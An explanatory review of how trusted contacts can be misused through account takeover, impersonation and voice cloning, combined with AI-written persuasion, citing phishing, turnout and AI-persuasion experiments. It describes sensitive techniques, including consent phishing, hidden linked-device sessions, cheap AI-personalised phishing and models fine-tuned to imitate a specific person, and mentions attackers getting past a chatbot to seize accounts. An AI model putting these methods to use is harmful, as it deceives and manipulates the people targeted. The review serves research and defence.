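# Persuasion Through Compromised Trusted Contacts: Account Takeover, Impersonation and Voice Cloning

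## What does it mean to persuade someone through a contact they trust?

Persuasion through a compromised trusted contact happens when someone sends a message while posing as a person the reader trusts, such as a relative, a friend, a colleague or a public figure whose posts they follow. The sender takes over the person's real account, impersonates them from a different one, or copies their voice. Criminals and intelligence services already use all three methods, mostly to get money or to break into more accounts. The newer worry is that someone could combine these methods with text that an AI system writes, tests and adjusts to the individual reader, to change what people think.

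In an invented case, Ruth lives in a town that will soon vote on selling its water company. She gets a long message from her brother Daniel's real account, under the photo she has seen for years and just below last week's exchange about their mother's hip. The message covers the sale price, the state of the pipes and what happened to bills in a nearby town that sold, and ends with a request that she vote no. It is a good message, but Daniel does not know it exists. Someone else has access to his account, and an AI system drafted the text after reading four years of the siblings' conversation.

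The message is the argument about the water company. The messenger is the person who seems to be making it, Daniel. The channel is whatever carries it, such as an account, a phone number or a voice on the line. Any one of these can be false while the other two are sound. The message reached Ruth through a genuine channel and may well be accurate, but the messenger is false. If the same text had come from a new number with Daniel's photo on it, the channel would have been false too.

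Separating the message from the messenger is useful because AI and account theft can change them independently. In machine-optimized persuasion, an AI system rewrites a text until more readers agree with it, while a stolen account changes who seems to be speaking without changing the words. Researchers can measure the effect of that change by sending the same words from a trusted contact and from someone else. The difference in responses is called the messenger effect. It could add to the effect of a well-made text, or a good enough argument could make the sender's name nearly irrelevant. Studying either effect alone won't show which is true. The two also overlap a little, since an intruder who can read old conversations can write a better message.

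### Takeover, impersonation and cloned voices

Account takeover means gaining control of someone's real account, so that messages come from the genuine address or profile. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) of a campaign that had given intruders access to thousands of individual messaging accounts. Someone inside such an account can read the owner's messages, see the contact list and write to people as the owner. How far back they can read depends on what they obtained. The agencies' follow-up three months later, *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), added that an intruder with the owner's backup key can also read old private and group conversations.

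The owner may not notice a takeover. Some takeovers lock the owner out, but others link a second phone or computer (a "linked device") to the account, so the owner and the intruder can both use the account. Díaz Alcalá (2026), in *Cybercriminals infiltrate genuine WhatsApp conversations in Malaga via unupdated iPhones*, reports a Spanish police warning about such invisible parallel sessions, which fraudsters used to ask the victims' trusted contacts for up to €1,000. Unnoticed access probably suits a persuader better, because an owner who is locked out will start warning people. But Ruth's reply would normally show up on Daniel's phone too, which could alert him.

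Impersonation means posing as a person from an account, number or address that is not theirs. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026), an entry in the American nonprofit's catalogue of attack techniques, describes attackers who pose as a known sender such as an executive, a colleague or a supplier. The impersonator needs a name, a photo and a few facts, and doesn't have to break into an account. But he must explain away the unfamiliar number, and the recipient sees no earlier conversation above his message. Another MITRE entry, *Compromise Accounts* (2020), explains that an attacker might still make the extra effort to take over an account because people who know an existing persona may already trust it.

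A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, made from recordings of them. It requires no account and gives the sender a cue that people use to recognise one another and have rarely had reason to doubt. But it doesn't provide the person's address, archive or contact list, which only takeover does. Senders also combine these methods, and impersonation is often a step towards takeover. According to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), impersonators have sent both texts and AI-generated voice messages in the name of senior officials since at least 2023. Their targets include the officials' relatives and acquaintances. The impersonators ask almost immediately to move the conversation to an encrypted app, and some then ask for a code that would let them copy the target's contact list.

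Some neighbouring cases fall outside the subject. Suppose Daniel had read the argument somewhere, found it convincing and forwarded it. The text might have started life in a propaganda office, but Daniel would be the real messenger, he would believe it, and Ruth could ask him about it. Or suppose he had asked a chatbot to write the message, read it over and pressed send. The wording would be a machine's and Daniel would still stand behind it. (An assistant that answers Ruth by itself, without Daniel ever looking, sits nearer the line. He has allowed it to speak for him, but he is not vouching for anything in particular that it writes.)

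An invented online persona differs from a real contact because the operator has to build trust from nothing. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that maps security tools to MITRE's catalogue, notes that the personas attackers create "may be fictitious or impersonate real people". A fictitious friend may persuade very well, but the operator cannot use the trust that a real person has already earned, and there is no real Daniel for Ruth to call.

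### Money, access and belief

Many people who misuse a trusted name want money. Others want access, such as a password, a login code or an introduction to the next target, and some want to change what the reader believes. Most of the evidence concerns money and access, so it supports conclusions about belief less strongly than it may seem to.

AsiaOne's *Woman's Whatsapp account hacked, sends friends $1,000 loan requests without her knowledge* (2026) describes an accounts assistant in Singapore, surnamed Chen, who opened a file from a familiar supplier. By that evening, about ten of her relatives, friends and colleagues had received messages from her WhatsApp account asking to borrow $1,000. Her sister, in Malaysia, found it strange that she wanted Singapore dollars. A colleague paid, but he happened to send the money to Chen's own number before the scammers could give him theirs, so nobody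 lost anything.

The scammers only needed that colleague to think for a few minutes that he was dealing with Chen, and he was evidently already willing to lend to her. If he had sent the money and learned the truth an hour later, the scam would still have worked. Whoever is writing to Ruth needs a lasting change of opinion rather than a single act such as a click or a transfer. She has to form a new opinion and still hold it on polling day, after talking to neighbours and quite possibly to Daniel, who will tell her he never wrote to her about pipes.

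Fraud results could also understate what a persuader would achieve, because people are warned about requests for money. The German TÜV association of technical inspectors, whose warning appears in News.at's *So hacken Betrüger Ihr WhatsApp* (2026), tells people never to transfer money on the strength of a chat message alone. That advice applies to a request for a loan but not to an opinion about a water company, which involves no payment or bank and gives Ruth no particular reason to check who is writing. Fraud records alone can't show whether fraud results overstate or understate a persuader's likely success.

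The aims can also be hard to separate within a single conversation. The impersonators in the FBI warning asked their targets for wire transfers, passport copies and introductions. They also chatted with them about trade and security policy, which the FBI says was meant to build rapport. Talking about politics is therefore poor evidence that the sender was trying to change anyone's political views.

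Some attackers try more directly to change what people believe. In June 2026 attackers took over the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, and posted pro-Iranian material on both. *Pro-Iran Hackers Outsmart Meta AI Chatbot, Access High-Profile Accounts* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes the posts as so out of character that they were easy to spot, and warns that subtler ones could follow. The episode doesn't show whether the posts changed any follower's mind.

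Studies of persuasion need to measure opinion and action separately, even when no one is being impersonated. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model that pushed one side or, in the control group, turned over information cards that leaned one way. Afterwards they rated their view again and chose whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to commit money. The model shifted both beliefs and behaviour. But the second rating came straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted, and the participants were talking to a chatbot rather than to anyone they knew.

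### When a true argument still deceives

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion uses facts and reasons that the person can examine. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning, and deception is the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction but puts more weight on whether the person is fully aware of the influence.

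Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough families: influence that bypasses reason, often because it is hidden; trickery; and pressure that stops short of coercion. The message to Ruth is manipulation on a hidden-influence account because she does not know who is influencing her, and on a trickery account because the sender has given her a false belief. On a pressure account, it depends on the wording. A line about how let down their mother would feel might qualify, but a comparison of water bills would not.

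If every figure in the message is correct, someone might object that nobody has deceived Ruth about anything that matters, since an argument is as good as its premises no matter who sends it.

On the narrow point of whether anyone has deceived her, the objection fails. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Nothing in this requires a false statement. A person can deceive by wearing a police uniform, or by saying something true in a fake accent, because the false belief is about the speaker. Ruth's false belief is that her brother is talking to her. (Deceiving also requires success. If she smells a rat, the sender has only tried.)

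It is harder to say whether this matters. If Ruth checked each figure and would have reached the same view from an anonymous leaflet, then her opinion rests on good reasons and the false name didn't affect it. But people rarely read a brother's message that way. Ruth treats Daniel's name as evidence that the message is reliable, because he pays the same water bills, isn't selling anything, and would have to face her at Christmas if he had misled her. She also assumes he hasn't left out inconvenient facts, which she can't confirm by checking the ones he included. If a stranger wrote the message, these are no longer good reasons to trust it.

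Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm because it subverts a person's own deliberation, but it causes outcome harm only if the person ends up worse off. If Ruth votes in her own interest, the sender has done her no outcome harm but has still taken away her chance to judge who was talking to her.

### What a login proves

Better account security would stop some of this, but a login establishes only a limited amount about the user. NIST, the US standards agency, describes authentication as establishing that someone trying to use a service controls the account's secrets, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Successful authentication gives the service reasonable assurance that today's user is the same one who came before. It doesn't establish that the account belonged to Daniel to begin with, which requires a separate process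 that NIST's *Glossary* lists as identity proofing.

Daniel's phone authenticates to the company's server without Ruth's involvement. She sees a name and a photo, and from these she concludes that the message came from his account, that the account is his, and that he is using it now. A login is good evidence for the claim about the account, but much weaker evidence that Daniel is the one typing.

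The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) describes attacks that exploit this gap. Victims log in on their provider's real page, then approve an app that the attackers control. The app can read and send email as the victim, and it keeps this access even if the victim changes the password. The login check works as designed, because the true owner passes it. Encryption doesn't close the gap either. In the Russian campaign that the FBI and CISA described, the attackers did not break the messaging apps' encryption. An encrypted channel protects an intruder's messages to Ruth just as well as it would protect Daniel's.

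An owner can also hand over the account on purpose. NIST states that its protections address stolen credentials, not credentials that owners share willingly, which very few technical controls can detect. If Daniel lent his login to a campaign group, Ruth would be as wrong about who was writing to her as if someone had stolen it.

To learn who is using Daniel's account, Ruth has to check outside it. The TÜV advice in News.at is to phone the person on the mobile number already stored, and never through WhatsApp. This is an out-of-band check, a confirmation over a separate channel, and it reaches Daniel rather than whoever is using his account. It works because Ruth places the call. If she instead receives a call in Daniel's voice, the caller has not had to log in to anything, and she has to judge by ear whether it is him.

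## How much does it matter that a message comes from someone the target knows?

People can be far more likely to click a link or hand over a password when the message appears to come from someone they know. Trust in the person sharing a news story also affects how much people believe it, though more modestly. Estimates of how much a friend's text raises voter turnout range from about half a percentage point to about eight. Whoever is writing to Ruth needs to know how a friend's name affects a political opinion, but few experiments have measured this.

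A clean test of the messenger effect would change only the sender's name between two randomly assigned groups. Most studies differ from this design in some way, and how they differ affects what we can conclude from their results.

### Clicks and passwords

The best-known experiment took place at Indiana University in April 2005. In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) used a simple program to collect public lists of friends from social networking sites, and soon had tens of thousands of relationships. They matched these against the university's address book to ensure that every target was a student there, and chose students aged 18 to 24 based on how much personal information the students had made public.

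The researchers then forged emails that seemed to come from one of each target's friends. They didn't break into any accounts, but the emails looked roughly like messages from a taken-over account. Each email linked to a site that asked for the student's university username and password, though its address plainly did not belong to the university. An attempt counted as a success only if the student entered a valid username and password. The university's login system checked them, and the researchers did not store them. A control group got the same message from an invented person with a university email address.

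Of the 487 students who got a message that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) gave up a working password. In the control group, 15 of 94 did (16%). The 95% confidence intervals are 68–76% and 9–23%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. After students logged in, the site told them that the server was overloaded and that they should try again later. A few came back and entered their passwords more than 80 times.

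Women fell for the message more often than men (77% against 65%). The researchers also report that it worked better when the apparent sender was of the opposite sex, but nearly all of that difference comes from the men. Among men, 68% responded when the apparent sender was a female friend and 53% when it was a male friend. Among women, the figures were 76% and 78%.

The 72% is not a reliable estimate for other settings. The targets were students at one university, and the researchers had picked them partly because they were exposed. The email also contained almost no text, so it had no argument that a friend's name could strengthen. A later team that copied its style used the words "Check this out". In 2005, these students had little reason to doubt a friend's address. Many insisted on the project's blog afterwards that the researchers must have hacked their email, because they didn't know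 that anyone could forge a sender.

The comparison group's messages didn't come from a complete stranger either. Jagatic and colleagues suspect that the invented sender's university address helped produce the 16%. They also cite a study at West Point, the US military academy, in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades from a colonel who did not exist. Following a link is a smaller step than giving up a password, but a stranger with the right rank and a good pretext evidently persuaded most of the cadets.

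The effect seems smaller when the target knows the sender only slightly. Moody, Galletta and Dunn (2017), in *Which phish get caught*, found that email from a known source significantly raised people's susceptibility to phishing. The earlier conference paper, *Which Phish Get Caught?* (2011), gives counts for 595 students. Two weeks after filling in what they thought was the whole study, the students received a bare link from either someone they had dealt with when signing up or a stranger at another university. Half of them (136 of 272) clicked when they knew the sender, compared with 34% (110 of 323) when they didn't.

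The known name also raised the click rate more when nothing else looked odd. When the link showed an ordinary web address, 56% clicked if the message came from the known sender and 34% if it came from the stranger. When the link showed a string of numbers, the rates were 43% and 34%.

Some of the apparent trust in a sender may be trust in the channel the message arrives through. *Spear Phishing Attacks* (Schneier, 2017) reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent more than 1,200 students a link to party pictures from a made-up sender. When the link came by email, 20% clicked, compared with 42.5% when it came as a Facebook message. When asked later, 16% said they had thought they might know the sender.

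Pooling the phishing literature gives a result that at first looks like a contradiction. Sommestad and Karlzén, in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, reviewed 48 papers and found that 36% of recipients fell for messages from strangers, against 20% for senders they should have trusted. The two reviewers think that differences in study design and target population may well explain this, and they are probably right, since the comparison sets one study's cover story and targets against another's. When they kept to comparisons within studies, adapting the email to its recipients made people 1.5 times as likely to fall for it. Switching to a better cover story made them almost six times as likely. (The second figure flatters the cover stories a little, because the reviewers decided which one was "better" after seeing the results.)

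### Trust in a news story

Giving up a password is different from believing a claim. *Who Shared It?* (Sterrett, Malato and colleagues, 2018) reports the closest large experiment on belief. The Media Insight Project, a collaboration between two American research bodies, surveyed 1,489 US adults online in late 2016. Participants first rated how far they trusted eight public figures on health, including Oprah Winfrey, Gwyneth Paltrow and the US Surgeon General. Each participant then saw a mock Facebook post in which one of the eight shared an article about diabetes. Some saw a figure they had rated trustworthy, and the rest saw one they had rated untrustworthy. The article's text was the same for everyone, but it carried the name of either the Associated Press, a large news agency, or DailyNewsReview.com, an outlet the researchers had invented.

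Participants then rated the article on points such as whether it got the facts right, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 5. With a trusted sharer, the article scored 3.48 under the Associated Press's name and 3.38 under the invented outlet's. With a distrusted sharer, it scored 3.15 and 3.08. Changing the sharer therefore moved the score by about a third of a point, while changing the outlet moved it by a tenth of a point or less. Participants don't seem to have noticed how little the outlet mattered, since those shown the agency's name were much more likely to say, when asked, that the outlet had raised their trust.

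The sharers were public figures, though, not friends. Sterrett and colleagues suggest that the effect might be stronger for someone the reader knows personally, but they didn't test that, and it could be weaker. Ruth may love her brother but not trust his views on diabetes. The experiment also compared trusted sharers with distrusted ones and included no neutral sharer, so some of the third-of-a-point difference may come from distrusted figures lowering participants' opinion of the article. A trusted sharer's advantage over a stranger would presumably be smaller.

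Samuel-Azran and Hayat's *Online news recommendations credibility* used real friends and a political subject, on a much smaller scale. In February 2017, 217 students at a private college in Israel let a script scan their Facebook friends. Each student then saw a made-up post in which one of those friends appeared to share a story from Al Jazeera English about activists at an American university who wanted to end student exchanges with Israel. The friend was either the one who had the most mutual friends with the student or one the script picked at random.

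Among students who distrusted Al Jazeera, those who felt closer to the friend found the story more credible. Closeness made almost no difference to students who trusted the outlet. Sterrett and colleagues looked for a similar interaction between sharer and outlet and found none. Students also said they were more likely to look for further information when the friend was close, which would be a problem for a persuader who relied on leaving things out.

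This is closer to Ruth's situation than anything involving celebrities, but it is weak evidence. The analysis used students' ratings of how close they felt rather than the kind of friend the script had assigned, so it loses much of the protection that random assignment offers. A student who tends to give generous ratings would score high on both closeness and credibility. The story also convinced hardly anyone, averaging 2.7 on a seven-point scale. Neither study measured whether people had changed their minds about anything. A student can believe that activists made a demand without changing their view on whether it should be met.

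### Turning out to vote

Researchers can use public records to confirm the outcome of experiments on turnout. During the 2018 US midterm campaign, an app called Outvote let users queue their phone contacts and text them reminders to vote. If a user had queued at least five people, the app randomly skipped each of them with a probability of 5%. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues used these skips to estimate the texts' effect on turnout.

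But users often didn't follow the app's plan. Many built long queues and gave up partway, and some texted friends the app had skipped. In the sample of 27,464 people the researchers chose, 43% of those the app had not skipped received a text, as did 17% of those it had skipped.

There are two ways to report a result like this. One can compare everyone the app skipped with everyone it didn't, whether or not a text arrived. This is the intention-to-treat effect, and after adjustment for people's voting history and other characteristics it came to 2.1 percentage points. But it averages in many people for whom the skip changed nothing. To estimate the effect on people who got a text only because the app hadn't skipped them, the researchers divided by the difference in the share texted:

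effect on those reached = 2.1 ÷ (0.43 − 0.17) ≈ 8 points

Schein and colleagues estimate the effect at 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 15.3. The interval is wide partly because the sample contained only 1,454 people whom the app had skipped. Even so, 8.3 points is very high for this field. They cite a meta-analysis that puts the average effect of campaign organisations' texts at 0.44 points.

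A trial in Georgia four years later found a much smaller effect. Vote Rev Action Fund's *High traffic on-the-spot relational turnout* (2023) describes how canvassers stopped passers-by before the state's December 2022 Senate runoff and asked them to text five friends or relatives. Passers-by looked up their friends in an app built on the voter register, which randomly assigned each one to be texted or not. Among 33,484 friends, turnout was 0.51 percentage points higher for those assigned a text than for the others (p = 0.085, one-tailed). An outside evaluator estimated the difference at 0.44 points (p = 0.11). The first estimate implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 1.2 points, so the texts may have had no effect.

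The gap between 8.3 and 0.51 points arises only partly because the first figure is the effect on people reached and the second is the effect on everyone assigned. According to the canvassers' records, most passers-by in Georgia did as they were asked, so the effect on people reached there was only 0.55 points. Among everyone assigned, the effects were 2.1 and 0.5 points, still a fourfold difference.

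Who chose to text whom probably explains more of the difference. Outvote's users had installed the app and picked their own recipients, and the estimate leans towards contacts who were early enough in the queue for the user to reach them. In Georgia, passers-by were doing a stranger a favour and could only name friends who appeared in the register. Staff saw some of them pretend to send the message. The wording is unlikely to explain the difference, since about 98% of Outvote's messages were the app's default text or a slight variation on it. But enthusiastic users may also raise the election in person, and their friends may already know that they care about it.

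Chance could also explain some of the gap. The two confidence intervals just about meet at 1.2 points, and statistically significant results from noisy studies usually overestimate the effect. A modest true effect, larger for keen senders than for reluctant ones, would fit the results of both trials.

In a third trial, organisers randomised whether to remind people who had already pledged to contact their friends. *High-traffic relational pledge collection* (2024) reports negligible differences in turnout across four states in 2022. This result does not show that friends' messages fail, because the trial tested only the reminder to the sender.

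Neither the Outvote trial nor the Georgia trial strictly measures the messenger effect, because the comparison group was meant to get no text rather than a text from a stranger. The Georgia result is close to the 0.44-point average for texts from organisations, which suggests that the friend's name added almost nothing. The Outvote result is far above that average, but the comparison is between different elections and different voters.

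A Facebook experiment came closer to isolating the effect of friends. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) tested voting messages on 61 million users during the 2010 congressional elections. Some users saw a message with details of their polling place, and others saw one that added the names and pictures of up to six friends who had reported voting. According to the summary in *Social networks and voter turnout*, people who saw the friends were 2.08% more likely to say they had voted than people who saw only the information. In the public records, which covered a smaller sample, they were 0.39% more likely to have voted. Seeing friends seems to have increased reported voting more than actual voting. Facebook sent both messages, and the friends appeared only as examples.

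Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. A banner at the top of the page, combined with stories about friends who had voted, raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend assigned the banner also raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 points, even if that person had not been assigned it. Close friends were the people a user interacted with most, about five for the average user. The effects on any one voter were tiny, but the researchers estimated that they added about 270,000 votes across the whole platform, two thirds of them from the effect on friends.

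### Why a known sender might matter

Four mechanisms could lie behind these results, and they don't all bear on opinions.

People may pay more attention to a message from a friend. That could explain the extra clicks and some of the turnout effect, since a reminder only works on someone who reads it. It doesn't explain the news experiments well, because the researchers showed the post to every participant.

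Jagatic and colleagues favor lowered suspicion as the explanation. They think the friend's name led students to overlook clues such as the web address, which was in plain sight. The results for numeric links in *Which Phish Get Caught?* also suggest this, since the known sender lost much of his advantage once something looked wrong. Lowered suspicion explains responses to risky requests, such as those for passwords and loans, much better than responses to voting reminders, which give the reader little to be suspicious about. In Ruth's case, it might mean she never asks what the message about the water company left out.

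People also do things because a friend has asked. Schein and colleagues point to earlier work in which appeals to vote worked better when the sender implied that he was counting on the recipient and would be disappointed if they didn't vote. This sense of obligation can lead people to act without changing their beliefs. Anyone in the United States can look up whether a person voted but not how, so a sense of duty to Daniel might get Ruth to the polling station more easily than it would change her vote.

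The last of the four mechanisms is credibility. *Which Phish Get Caught?* draws on an older theory that people who know nothing about a source's expertise find a familiar source more believable than an unfamiliar one. Of the four, this mechanism leads most directly to a changed opinion and best fits the news experiments. It explains little in the turnout trials, because hardly anyone doubts that the election is taking place.

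None of these experiments separates the four. Schein and colleagues offer overlapping explanations for their result and leave them for others to test. If credibility matters most for opinions, the most relevant evidence is also the thinnest, consisting of one study of celebrities and one of 217 students.

The turnout trials can't fill the gap, because about three quarters of the people Outvote skipped voted anyway, so the texts mostly urged people towards something they already did. Ruth may start out in favour of the sale. To find out whether Daniel's name would persuade her, researchers would have to send the same argument under a friend's name and a stranger's, then ask people their views some weeks later.

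Few have tried this, for practical reasons. Jagatic and colleagues needed their ethics board to waive consent, and some subjects later wanted them fired or prosecuted, even though the email contained no politics. Researchers could avoid the deception by asking real friends to send the argument, as Outvote's users sent their reminders. But a real friend would know what he had sent and could defend it if the reader replied.

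## How persuasive is machine-written text, and would a friend's name add to it?

In text conversations between strangers, AI systems now change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. They can also write phishing emails that draw as many clicks as those written by professionals. But the most persuasive text is long and full of figures, and most people don't write to friends or family that way. A friend's name might make such a text more persuasive, or the unusual style might reveal that the sender is an impostor. No published experiment seems to have tested which of these happens.

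### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI model or a person who argued for that stance, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference between the other groups' final ratings and the control group's.

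The weakest human group was 132 people from an online survey panel, who moved opinion by 4.7 points. The researchers also held a tournament among 1,154 such people and invited back roughly the best tenth. These 87 people moved opinion by 7.2 points. Nineteen canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved it by 6.9 points. The best group, 56 competitive debaters including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points.

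Most of this effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A message to Ruth would therefore matter much more for a vote next week than for one next year.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

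The AI models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters mainly because they supplied more information. In the opinion experiments, the researchers had told the models to argue with facts and evidence, and they wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. The debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. An AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. Across the groups, the average number of claims predicted the size of the effect closely (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

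A correlation across thirteen groups is weak evidence about causes, but the researchers also ran a direct test, limiting some AI models to the debaters' message length and pace. The number of claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and the effect fell from about 14 points to about 10. That matched the effect of the debaters, who by then had spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies. The test changed length and pace together, so it can't show which mattered more.

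The instruction to rely on information came from an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in the UK. It compared a plain instruction to be persuasive with several strategies from the research literature. The information strategy moved opinion by 10.6 points and the plain instruction by 8.3. Some subtler strategies did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's own values. This is compatible with Akbulut and colleagues' experimental finding that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

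Personalization added little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included facts such as age and party. On average this raised the effect by 0.43 points, and no method raised it by more than one point. An intruder in Daniel's account would have much richer material, so the result may not carry over completely. But it suggests that four years of family messages would improve the argument about the water company less than one might fear, though they may be more useful for sounding like Daniel.

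Most of these figures come from conversations, whereas Ruth received a single message. In the 2025 project, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model in one experiment and 52% more in another, which puts the single message's effect at about 7 points. So the sender would gain by drawing Ruth into an exchange, though each reply would give her or Daniel another chance to notice something was wrong. About 40% of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

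### AI-written phishing

Phishing experiments measure clicks rather than beliefs, but one varied both the apparent sender and the author of the text. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 9,129 employees of a large American university, run with the university's security team. The test emails imitated lateral phishing, which is phishing sent from a taken-over account to that account's own contacts or colleagues. A communications professional and the AI model GPT-4 each wrote three emails from the same instructions. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked the link.

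| Apparent sender and topic | Professional's email | GPT-4's email |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor, about professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| A university office, about glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| An unfamiliar employee, about a job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Changing the sender and topic made a far larger difference than changing the author. GPT-4 had a clear advantage only in the eclipse email. If a known sender made AI-written text especially effective, GPT-4's advantage should have been largest in the email under the supervisor's name, but it had no advantage there.

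This is the closest anyone has come to testing the combination, but it still falls well short. The topic changed along with the sender, so it is unclear how many people clicked because of the supervisor's name. Some of those who were fooled happened to have discussed professional development with their supervisor that same day. A supervisor also has authority over the recipient, which Daniel does not have over Ruth. Each cell of the table rests on a single email, so the eclipse result might reflect one good draft.

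The GPT-4 emails were the same for every recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised emails at a German university. A program searched the web for each employee's email address, and AI models turned the results into a short profile and then an email from an invented sender, such as a conference organiser. Each email cost about three cents. Of the recipients, 10.0% clicked, compared with about 4% for generic emails. When a researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets, 24.2% clicked.

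The gap between 4% and 10% probably overstates the effect of personalization. Most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the search had found nothing, and they may differ from the rest. Among employees with a public profile, generic emails had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the group. The third of employees with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the models reused less of the wording when they had more material, which may explain the difference, but people with a large public presence may also be warier.

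A smaller experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found no gap between AI and human experts. It divided 101 people into four groups. Fully automated emails and emails from human experts each drew clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% in the control group. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference. Czybik and colleagues deliberately used modest models that attackers could run on their own machines, and they describe their result as a lower bound. Better models would probably close some of the gap they found with the human expert.

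### Which details raise suspicion?

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied how personal detail can backfire. They asked 180 working Americans for their employer, job title and duties, the first name of a colleague and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote each person eight phishing emails, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew the emails were simulated. They rated how convincing each one was, said what they would do with it, and explained their highest and lowest ratings.

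More detail helped on average. Ratings rose from 56.6 out of 100 when the model had only the employer to 64.3 when it had all the details, and the share who said they would open the link rose from 32% to 43%. Participants were answering about a hypothetical inbox, so the trend is more informative than the absolute levels.

Participants explained that some details in the emails were wrong. One email asked for lesson plans from someone who never writes them, and another mentioned a team that did not exist. Participants also distrusted vague references to a project or a conference, and they disliked flattery, stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well", and greetings that were too formal or too casual for their office. Some would have expected a phone call or a Teams message instead of an email. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative.

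An intruder in Daniel's account would avoid several of these mistakes. The message would arrive where Daniel's messages always do, and the intruder could take correct details about the family from the archive. Tone is harder to get right. Readers presumably have much firmer expectations about how a particular colleague writes than about how an unknown person in human resources does. The experiment did not test this, because none of the 1,436 emails participants rated came in the colleague's own name. Some emails mentioned the colleague, and these did best, but they were also all at the highest level of detail.

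### Can a model write like one particular person?

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built imitations of 12 people from their message histories and tested them on 114 of those people's acquaintances. The acquaintances held three-minute text chats, sometimes with the real person and sometimes with an imitation, and judged after each one whether they had been talking to a human. They judged the real person to be human 71% of the time and the best imitation to be human 44% of the time.

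How the researchers built the imitation made a large difference. The best one was a small, freely available model, further trained on the person's own messages and connected to a store of facts about that person's life. Larger commercial models were given a similar store and a sample chat but no extra training, and they passed at most 25% of the time. Their replies were too polished and enthusiastic. The trained models got the tone right more often but sometimes changed the subject for no reason. Training cost less than $5, and 500 example messages, probably fewer than Daniel and Ruth have exchanged, were enough to equal the best commercial model.

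In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a model more material for imitating one of the researchers: an archive of 434,085 messages from more than ten years, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends and colleagues then chatted with two partners at once and had to pick out the real man. They picked the model over another friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the man himself over the model in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from guessing, but with so few rounds the study could easily have missed a real difference.

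People weren't reliable at this even without a machine involved. In the same project, 30 students who knew each other well tried to tell a friend from another friend's imitation, and succeeded in 17 rounds of 30. But the rules made it hard. Players had to discuss set topics, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions to catch each other out. Ruth could simply ask Daniel how the hospital appointment went. (An intruder with the archive might know.)

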